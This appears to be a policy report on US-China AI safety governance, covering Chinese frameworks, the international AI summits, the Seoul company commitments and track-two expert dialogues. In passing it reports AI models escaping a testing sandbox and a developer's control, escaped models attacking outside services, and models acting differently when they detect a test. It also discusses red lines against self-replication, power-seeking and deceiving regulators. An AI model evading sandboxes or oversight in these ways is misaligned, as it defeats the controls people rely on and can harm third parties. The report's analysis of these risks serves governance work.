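An earlier state benchmark had a similar gap between what it was designed to test and what was published. According to ChinAI, the safety benchmark of the state institute CAICT has test topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". Its May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, meaning false statements made up by a model. All 15 models hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time.

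### Industry pledges and laboratory frameworks

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release and invest in frontier safety research. Zhipu, now Z.AI, had already signed an international pledge in Seoul that May. Other countries can check whether companies keep a few of these promises, for example by seeing whether they have published a safety report, but no authority can penalise a signatory for breaking the rest.

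Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no power to inspect companies. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese contact, which the SI Dialogue will need to move beyond trade officials.

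The most specific commitment comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines", early warnings that call for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and "red lines", beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models for seven risks, including cyberattacks, self-replication and scheming against their operators. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

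The laboratory's red lines set a point at which to stop, which the national framework does not. But the laboratory checks its own compliance, and the companies that make China's most widely used models have not adopted these red lines.

| Commitment | What it requires on frontier risks | Who checks | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Almost nothing, since the tests are mainly about content | Companies and the internet regulator | Public lists of registered services, without test results |
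| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Regulators | Too recent to judge |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance on loss of control, cyberattacks and agents | Companies, third parties, regulators' spot checks | An official says routine testing has gaps |
| Industry pledges, 2024 | Red teaming and safety research | The companies themselves | A few published reports |
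| Shanghai AI Laboratory framework, 2025 | Suspension when a model crosses a red line | The laboratory | Published tests of Chinese and foreign models |

### How Chinese and American testing compare

American companies publish more about the dangers of their own models than Chinese companies do, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Reuters noted in September that China has not proposed the kind of monitors inside companies that Anthropic advocates. Chinese standards let developers choose whether to commission outside assessments.

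Chinese laboratories publish a lot about capabilities. Moonshot published capability results for Kimi K3, but the best-known finding about the model's safety came in August, when it got around a sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. A developer that runs such tests itself can learn about an escape before release, which matters because Moonshot could not recall K3's weights after releasing them.

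Nationality explains only part of the difference. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.AI and DeepSeek got a D, as did the American companies Meta and xAI. The institute grades companies partly on what they disclose, so a company that tests its models well but publishes little would score badly. Still, the grades suggest that the gap is between the three leading American companies and all the others.

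The best Chinese data from 2026 come from outside the companies. Concordia AI launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform at the Shanghai conference on 19 July. It found that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. A Beijing organisation was able to publish this at a state showcase, which suggests that frontier risk is not a forbidden subject. The newsletter also reports that Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, a sign that at least one Chinese company is willing to delay a model's full release.

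Open weights partly make up for thin reports, because outside researchers can test the model without anyone's permission. Chinese standards envisage this kind of audit. Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in after more tightly restricted American models were less useful. But open weights give the same access to anyone who wants to remove the safeguards.

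Chinese regulators also have too many models to examine them all closely. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Examining the handful near the frontier would be enough for an agreement with Washington, though.

Chinese company leaders, meanwhile, are pursuing the kind of AI development that the national framework warns about. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet systems far beyond human ability. American companies are also pursuing recursive self-improvement, but their leaders talk much more about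 its risks.

### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's essay on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Qing Yuan argues that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even become a major threat to human survival.

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls this warning about human extinction the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal explains the Party line to officials, and its editors do not print such warnings by accident. *Qiushi*'s website published an extract on 27 November that still included the warning, so apparently no one had reconsidered it in the days since it first appeared.

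Others read the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The warning is one sentence in a long article, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and Qing Yuan does not propose slowing down.

The *Qiushi* essay warns of a possible threat to human survival, but it recommends that governments begin cooperating on what it calls low-sensitivity topics, such as climate alerts, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust from there. The SI Dialogue, with its incident channel, starts with sensitive topics, so Chinese officials have already gone further with Washington than the essay recommends for governments in general.

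Countries have different rules on which software flaws to report, when to act on them and how to disclose them. In the essay, Qing Yuan blames these mismatched rules for delaying the response to several flaws in widely used open-source models, which hurt companies in dozens of countries this year. An incident channel without agreed thresholds would be prone to the same delays.

### Concern, positioning or both

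Much evidence supports the view that Beijing's safety language is diplomacy. It wins support in poorer countries, gives a new organisation in Shanghai a purpose, and presents American export controls as a danger to everyone. Beijing was hostile when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Global Times called his essay a "Cold War script". But in the same week TC260 published its own warning about AI that improves itself faster than people can control, so Beijing apparently objected more to Amodei than to what he said.

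Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, explain the contradiction similarly. Alongside his proposal, Amodei called for tighter chip controls and presented the Chinese Communist Party as the main obstacle. Official replies attacked those parts and said little about pacing. Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy told them of growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one response.

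A statement's audience is a fair test of its purpose. A UN speech reaches foreigners and requires nothing of China, while *Qiushi* addresses Party officials in Chinese and the agent guidelines put duties on Chinese companies. The framework's loss-of-control scenario dates from 2024, before the current talks. TC260 also releases each edition in September, so the timing of the latest one, ten days before Xi's visit to the White House, was probably routine.

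Collections of quotations are weaker evidence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gathers official statements, including one that AI must not turn into a "runaway wild horse". The statements are real, but MIRI wants a treaty and was looking for encouraging signs. Someone with the opposite aim could collect just as many Chinese promises to speed up AI development.

Beijing's concern about frontier AI risk is probably real, though Beijing also uses it to its advantage. The concern is strongest where frontier AI could worsen threats that already worried the Chinese state, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote on 13 September that advanced American models, including Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical systems. Chinese leaders are also highly suspicious of American motives. A channel for warning about escaped agents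 would suit them well, but they would suspect that a joint cap on training was designed to keep them behind.

### What serious conduct would look like

The coming AI law is a better test of China's commitment to safety. More references to human control or a fourth edition of the framework next September would prove little. A serious law would name loss of control and weapons knowledge as risks, set a threshold for testing before release, and let a regulator block the release of any model that fails. If the law only extends the existing content rules to agents, sceptics such as Harding will have a strong argument.

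Regulators could act sooner by adding frontier tests to the registration process they already run. They would have to publish only which models took the tests and whether they passed, not the questions. This would also give Chinese delegates something concrete to compare with American practice in the next round of talks.

Companies can show good faith by making sacrifices that outsiders can see. The clearest example would be a Chinese laboratory that keeps the weights of a strong model private, or delays their release for months, because its own tests found a danger. This would be even more convincing if the laboratory held to its decision after a competitor released a similar model.

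The hardest test of Beijing's safety commitments is an accident involving a Chinese model. American companies have publicly disclosed several escapes by their own models, under pressure and sometimes late. If a Chinese model escapes onto foreign networks, the authorities could treat it as an *anquan* issue in the sense of state security and keep it quiet. If they instead warned Washington promptly, before foreign researchers had found the source, that would be better evidence of Beijing's commitment to safety than all three editions of the framework.

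## What the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi changed

China has also made international promises about AI, some of them alongside the United States. Before the two governments had a working dialogue of their own, they met at international AI summits, first at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and then in South Korea, France and India. Each summit ended with a voluntary statement. The first and last statements were the only ones that both the United States and China signed.

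| Text | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Severe risk from frontier AI |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Severe risk and thresholds for it |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Access, sustainability and jobs |
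| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Spreading the benefits of AI |

### From catastrophe to access

The Bletchley Declaration is the strongest statement on AI danger that both the United States and China have signed. In it, twenty-eight countries and the European Union accepted that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They attributed the danger to deliberate misuse and problems of control, and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, while each country wrote its own policies.

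The Bletchley Declaration's promises are loose. It uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and a government could have done nothing afterwards without clearly breaking it. The more practical work happened without China from the start. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of Western and allied governments agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test models before release.

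The Seoul summit repeated this pattern. Leaders representing ten countries and the European Union signed its declaration, and the list in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) does not include China. The group was small and mostly made up of American allies, so China's absence was hardly a refusal. China did take part in the ministers' meeting the next day, but it did not sign their statement, which had the most specific safety language of any summit. The ministers described models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They also wanted governments to agree on common risk thresholds before the next summit.

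The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and filled the agenda with access, energy use, employment and investment, including €109 billion for AI projects in France. China was among about 60 signatories, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain complained that the text was vague on global governance and weak on national security.

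By the New Delhi summit, the focus had moved decisively from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Secure and trusted AI is one of seven themes in the summit's declaration, which also include economic growth, science, skills and wider access to AI resources (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The declaration contains only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

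The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. ThePrint (2026) lists the United States, China and Russia among the 88 countries and organisations that had endorsed it by the close, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

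### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The most demanding promises came from companies. At Seoul, 16 of them, including Zhipu (now Z.AI), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit, according to the wording reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs:

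- **I.** Assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- **II.** Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduces them, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
- **III.** Explain how the company will choose and apply mitigations (safeguards) to stay within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
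- **IV.** Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold. If no mitigation can keep the risk below it, do not develop or deploy the model at all.
- **V.** Keep investing in the ability to do all this.
- **VI.** Assign responsibility and resources for it inside the company.
- **VII.** Publish how the company is carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Share the rest with trusted bodies such as the home government.
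- **VIII.** Explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks.

Paragraph IV matters most because it covers development as well as release. A company that promised only not to release a dangerous model could still lose control of it during testing, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

But paragraph IV depends on paragraph II, which lets each company set its own thresholds. Tech Monitor noted in 2024 that the signatories had no common, precise definition of them. Suppose two companies train equally capable models. One treats useful help with a known pathogen as intolerable, while the other applies that standard only to help with designing a new one. The first company may have to stop while the second continues, even though both are honoring their commitments.

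Paragraph VII would do little to build trust between the two countries. Z.AI would share its sensitive findings with Beijing and OpenAI with Washington, and neither government would be required to pass them on to the other.

### Who kept the promise

In February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the British government added companies to the list of signatories. MLex (2025) reported a marked increase in Chinese companies. MiniMax and 01.AI joined Zhipu, making three Chinese signatories out of 20. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whose models now matter more, were not on the list.

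METR, which evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies that had published such a framework by the end of 2025. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. No Chinese company was among them, although all three Chinese signatories had promised a framework. The nearest Chinese equivalent came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed at Seoul.

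The timing suggests that the deadline set at Seoul led some companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had written frameworks before that summit, but Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft. California has since required the largest developers to publish frameworks, under a law that took effect in January 2026.

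The frameworks are incomplete. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the 12 on 65 criteria in late 2025, with results from 8 to 35 percent. Almost none gave a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept or stated which abilities would make it pause development. Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control.

Competition has also weakened companies' promises to stop development when safeguards fall short. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. In February 2026, just after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt training whenever its safety measures fell short, arguing that a pause by one company would only put less careful developers in the lead. If companies in one country will not hold back alone,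 voluntary promises will not restrain companies in two rival countries.

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos to the public is the closest any company has come to applying paragraph IV, but it still gave selected organisations access and kept developing stronger models.

### The institutes and the shared report

The summits also left two institutions behind. At Seoul, the governments that signed the leaders' declaration agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Members jointly tested one of Meta's open-weight models to see whether their methods gave comparable results. Bessent has since proposed this kind of exchange to China.

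China is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. When the network began, China had no single institute to send, and the association that Chinese institutions set up at the Paris summit cannot inspect companies. The larger obstacle is probably political. American officials use the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to measure how far behind Chinese models are, so they are unlikely to share its methods freely with Beijing.

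British and American testers can examine the best Chinese models, as they did with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because the weights are public. The leading American models are closed, so Chinese testers can use them only through a company's interface, if at all, and never before release. Beijing would therefore gain more than Washington from joint testing of unreleased models, which helps explain why the narrow proposals are limited to comparing methods.

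American politics also hurt the network. The United States removed the word "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025, Britain had already replaced it with "security" in its own, and the network dropped it at the end of the year. Testing continued, but a group of allies focused on security is harder for China to join.

China is one of about 30 governments that nominated members of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley governments commissioned. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and about 100 independent experts write it. It summarises the evidence on misuse, malfunctions and wider social harm, and makes no policy recommendations. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

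A shared account of the evidence is useful to negotiators. If an American official brings up models that behave differently once they detect a test, a Chinese counterpart can't easily dismiss this as an American scare, because the 2026 report describes it and Beijing backed that report. Bengio confirmed to TIME that the United States, which had supported the first edition, had declined to support the second. The United States did stay in the network that excludes China.

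### The Shenzhen consensus

The latest joint text comes from APEC, which is not part of the summit series. APEC works by consensus, so Washington and Beijing must both accept all of its wording. On 17 November 2026 Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials this year, told reporters that members had discussed the safe deployment of AI and reached an "important consensus" on AI issues, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* that he gave no details.

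The leaders' declaration two days later has one sentence on such dangers. In the English version (APEC, 2026), leaders encourage members to tackle data leaks, online fraud and "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies". In the Chinese version, *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (APEC, 2026), the last item is the misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". The English text hardly mentions AI outside the names of APEC programmes and meetings. Neither version mentions loss of control.

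The difference in wording may come from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". In July, before Washington and Beijing disagreed publicly over the term, APEC members issued a statement that used "AI" throughout. The phrase "digital and emerging technologies" would have let the Americans avoid a word their president rejects and the Chinese avoid the term "super intelligence". If this guess is right, the two governments could agree on a sentence about misuse only by leaving out the name of the technology in one language.

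The July statement, from a forum in Chengdu, went further. In the Chinese text, APEC members encouraged AI development that puts *anquan* first and support for open-source models with strong safeguards. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and APEC's English summary uses "secure", so each government could read the word in its preferred sense.

Before the APEC summit in Shenzhen, China sought support for a statement that paired safe and trusted AI with wider use in health care, education and energy, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). APEC leaders issued a statement on technology, jobs and prosperity that encouraged the use of new technology in all three fields but made no commitments on AI risk. If this statement came from China's proposal, most of the safety content was dropped. Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways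 from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, found "more pomp and circumstance than substance" in the meeting as a whole.

### A common vocabulary or cheap words

The British government said in 2023 that the Bletchley summit had established a "shared understanding" of the risks of frontier AI, and some later events fit that claim. Bessent and Xi now talk about the same dangers that the United States and China accepted at Bletchley, misuse and loss of control. In September 2026, officials from the two countries agreed on matching texts for a dialogue and an incident channel without having to argue in public about whether such incidents could happen.

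This claim is weaker than it looks, however. Xi had called for AI to stay under human control in his own initiative two weeks before Bletchley, so he didn't get the idea from the summit. The vocabulary has also remained general. According to the Chinese account of the SI Dialogue, the two sides still had no shared definition of major risk three years after signing a declaration about it.

The sceptical reading is that states sign texts that place no real demands on them, and the record of signatures mostly supports it. China did not join the Seoul ministers' statement, which listed specific dangers and planned thresholds, while both powers endorsed the New Delhi text, which placed no obligations on them. It is also hard to find a decision by either government that a summit text changed. Washington kept tightening chip controls after Bletchley, and Beijing went on encouraging companies to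 release open weights.

Yet Washington's refusal to sign in Paris weakens the sceptics' case that signatures are worthless, since if they were, the Americans could have signed the text and ignored it. They evidently thought that even a voluntary text would lend support to rules they opposed. Promises can therefore hurt a government politically even if they have no practical effect, and governments consider this before they sign.

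The best evidence that the summits changed conduct comes from companies, and nearly all of it is from outside China. The companies had a specific document to produce by a deadline, and anyone could see which ones missed it. The governments set themselves no comparable task. The summits seem to have given the United States and China a list of dangers that both can mention without losing face, which makes talks easier to start but has not restrained either side.

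The SI Dialogue could soon show whether that list is more useful. If officials define a reportable incident using the dangers in the Bletchley and Seoul texts, such as a model that copies itself or evades oversight, the summits will have saved them years of argument. If they must first agree on what "risk" means, the two governments never really shared the vocabulary in those texts.

Z.AI, MiniMax and 01.AI could also settle part of the question by publishing the frameworks they promised, with thresholds outsiders can test. It would count for more if a company in either country stopped developing a model under paragraph IV while a foreign competitor continued, but none has done so yet.

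Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. If the US and China both signed another declaration on access and growth, it would be weak evidence against the sceptics. Their signatures on a text that again named severe risks and set a date for common thresholds would be stronger evidence, especially if both governments met the date.

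## What unofficial talks between experts have achieved

Between the summits, small groups of American and Chinese experts kept meeting, though they could not make commitments for their governments. One group met 14 times between October 2019 and June 2026, while the two governments held only one official meeting on AI. Its members agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and they published this about seven months before Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima. This is the strongest success anyone claims for unofficial talks. The documents show that the experts agreed on the principle before the presidents did, but not that they influenced the presidents.

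### How the talks work

Think tanks, universities and charities usually convene track-two talks, often with funding from private donors. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS run the group that met 14 times. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, funded it. The delegations met in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic.

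Most participants are former officials, scholars or company staff. Because they hold no office, they can suggest a compromise that a diplomat could not mention without seeming to offer it. R. David Edelman, an American participant, said in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" over the results. Governments can use some of the ideas or none of them.

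Off-the-record talks keep individual remarks confidential, but the hosts may still publish conclusions. In October 2025, American and Chinese experts held four days of such talks in Beijing on the digital economy, including chips and AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates and the recommendations they agreed to make to the two governments, but not who objected or which ideas they dropped.

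Track 1.5 talks include serving officials as well as unofficial experts. On 25 August 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, convened about 40 people in Beijing to discuss US-China relations as a whole. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) mentions officials from Chinese government departments but, on the American side, only figures from strategic and business circles. If no American officials attended, Chinese officials heard American views first-hand, while the US government had to rely on a report of the talks.

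Ideas reach governments when experts brief officials, publish papers or know the people in charge. Colin Kahl, who led the American side of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, was the Pentagon's head of policy until 2023. Edelman, another former official, said people in government have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies" and depend on outsiders for them.

### Brookings, Tsinghua and the nuclear statement

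In January 2025 Kahl said that consistent teams had held 11 rounds of talks under two American administrations, according to a Brookings transcript (2025). But Xiao and Zhu wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the discussions advanced haltingly from 2019 to 2024 because of growing strategic differences. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, remembers meetings that seemed to achieve nothing, followed by sudden progress.

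By spring 2024 the two teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the rules that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and keep harm to civilians proportionate. They also agreed that such weapons need "appropriate human oversight or control". The word "or" allows very different practices, since a supervisor watching a screen exercises oversight even if the machine chooses the targets.

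They were much firmer on nuclear weapons, saying that "humans, and not AI-enabled systems" must control the final decision to use them and be responsible for it. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons also called for human control, but it did not mention AI or responsibility.

The teams also worked on vocabulary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomy and automation" and "lethality". They compared the definitions their own governments had published and did not negotiate common ones. By June 2026 each side had released three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The official negotiators need similar work on the terms "incident" and "major risk".

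The dialogue's members do not publicly claim that it led to the Lima statement. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, the announcement of the event where Kahl spoke, counts the experts' agreement on nuclear decisions among the dialogue's significant contributions. That claim is only about the experts, not their governments. According to the 2024 commentary, the teams worked quietly partly to help their governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar who has taken part in track-two talks, credits the nuclear consensus to Xi and Biden and calls track two a supplementary channel.

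Official papers do not credit the experts either. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) traces the Geneva meeting of May 2024 to the Biden-Xi summit six months earlier. Its list of the departments that sent officials includes neither country's defence ministry. Weeks before the meeting, the Brookings commentary had urged the governments to use their talks to discuss military AI.

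The US had also committed to the nuclear principle before the experts wrote their text. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Kahl ran the Pentagon's policy office when the Pentagon published the review, so the American experts probably got the idea from the government.

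If the dialogue made a difference, it was more likely in Beijing. Years of meetings could have shown Chinese officials that Washington would accept a narrow sentence on nuclear use without demanding wider concessions. This is plausible, but no public document confirms it.

### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading computer scientists and governance experts from China and the West. The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists later meetings in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, but none for 2026.

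Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who heads Tsinghua's AI college, attended the Venice meeting. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who went to the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there on safety and red lines, Silicon UK reported.

The Beijing group's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024) sets out five red lines and proposes ways to enforce them. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross a line, and developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

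The Venice meeting, in September 2024, concentrated on enforcement. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' account, the Safe AI Forum, a project of the Californian nonprofit FAR.AI, hosted it in collaboration with the Berggruen Institute. Berggruen published the resulting statement in its magazine, Noema, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. It has also paid for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, so two of the best-known dialogues share a backer.

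The table sets the Beijing red lines beside what governments have accepted since 2023.

| Red line (March 2024) | Nearest text that both governments accept | Nearest text from one side |
|---|---|---|
| No AI copies or improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Bletchley's general warning about problems of control | The Seoul ministers, including the American one, named models that copy themselves. China's Framework 3.0 says people need to watch self-improvement. |
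| No AI takes actions that unduly increase its power | Bletchley's general warning about problems of control | China's 2024 framework described an AI that acquires resources and competes with humans for control. |
| No AI substantially helps anyone design weapons of mass destruction | Bletchley's concern about misuse in biotechnology | The Seoul ministers named help for non-state groups making chemical or biological weapons. |
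| No AI can carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious losses | Bletchley's concern about cybersecurity, and the planned incident channel | China's Framework 3.0 warns of agents that decide to launch attacks. |
| No AI can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four | Bletchley's general warning about problems of control | The Seoul ministers named models that escape oversight by deceiving people. |

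Both governments accept that most of these dangers exist, but neither has formally prohibited crossing any of the five lines. The only line both presidents have drawn concerns nuclear decisions, and it is not one of the five.

The scientists also set a stricter test than the governments did. Three of their lines forbid an ability, so a developer would have to stop before a model could do the dangerous thing. Governments speak of keeping AI under human control, which a developer can claim to have until it fails. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models attacked outside services. The attacks came close to the scientists' line on cyberattacks and may have crossed it, depending on the losses. The governments responded to such risks by planning a way to warn each other.

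The first line has an exception that companies could use. Laboratories in both countries want models that help train their successors. If staff approve each run and take some part in it, however small, a company could argue that it has stayed within the wording.

Official policy comes closest to the scientists' requests on incident reporting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the Venice text, asked experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans. Two years later, Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel. But aviation and nuclear power have had incident reporting for decades, so the negotiators could have thought of it without IDAIS.

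The organisers do have some evidence that the talks reached senior people in China. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that participants met senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day in Beijing, and that the officials were enthusiastic about the statement. Their enthusiasm was not much of a concession, since Xi had called for human control of AI five months earlier. One official Chinese statement collected by MIRI even calls for humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

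Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, attended that meeting, but by the end of 2025 his company had not published the safety framework it promised under the Seoul commitments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory did publish a framework, with its own red lines, in July 2025. IDAIS met in Shanghai that month, and its scientists may have influenced the framework.

### Company experts in Geneva

In July and October 2023, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The Financial Times made the meetings public in January 2024, citing people with knowledge of the talks. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, an Italian summary of that report, the governments knew about the meetings. Participants said the two sides had discussed AI's risks and encouraged investment in safety research.

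The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that specialises in conflict regions, convened the meetings, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions, while ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. DailyAI adds that the organisers briefed Google DeepMind, which did not take part.

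The two sides were therefore poorly matched, because the Americans and Canadians worked for companies that build frontier models and the Chinese did not. An Anthropic researcher, for example, could not have asked a counterpart from a Chinese company how it tested its models.

Weeks after the second meeting, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official AI talks. The timing suggests the meetings may have had some influence, but the Bletchley summit and months of ordinary diplomacy took place in the same period. No text from Geneva was published, so outsiders can't tell which ideas, if any, passed from the meetings to the governments.

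### Who is in the room

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment hosted a closed track-two meeting in Singapore. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff there for access to Claude Mythos, and the company refused. The request alarmed the US National Security Council. US officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

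If the officials were right, a supposedly private expert was carrying a message for the Chinese state. Tsinghua CISS is part of a state university, and its founding chair was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Such ties make Chinese participants' views weak evidence of independent Chinese opinion. They also make the participants more useful as messengers, because a proposal they support is more likely to have official approval already or to get it.

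The Singapore story also shows that confidentiality can fail. A company whose private conversation ends up with the National Security Council may send more junior staff next time, or none. The disclosure didn't stop the official talks, and Trump and Xi agreed to their AI dialogue the following month.

Legal and travel risks also discourage people from attending talks. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, writes that direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become increasingly limited. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao wants scientists to be able to attend without worrying that doing so will make later travel harder. American export law can treat telling a foreigner about controlled technology as an export, and China's draft controls on 23 AI technologies may create a similar worry for Chinese experts.

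The subject matter adds to the problem because the experts who know the most about dangerous capabilities also have the most to hide. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that participants may disclose capabilities their governments want to keep secret.

An analyst quoted in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* said in May that it had become "increasingly difficult" to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI, but thought a positive signal from Trump and Xi could change that.

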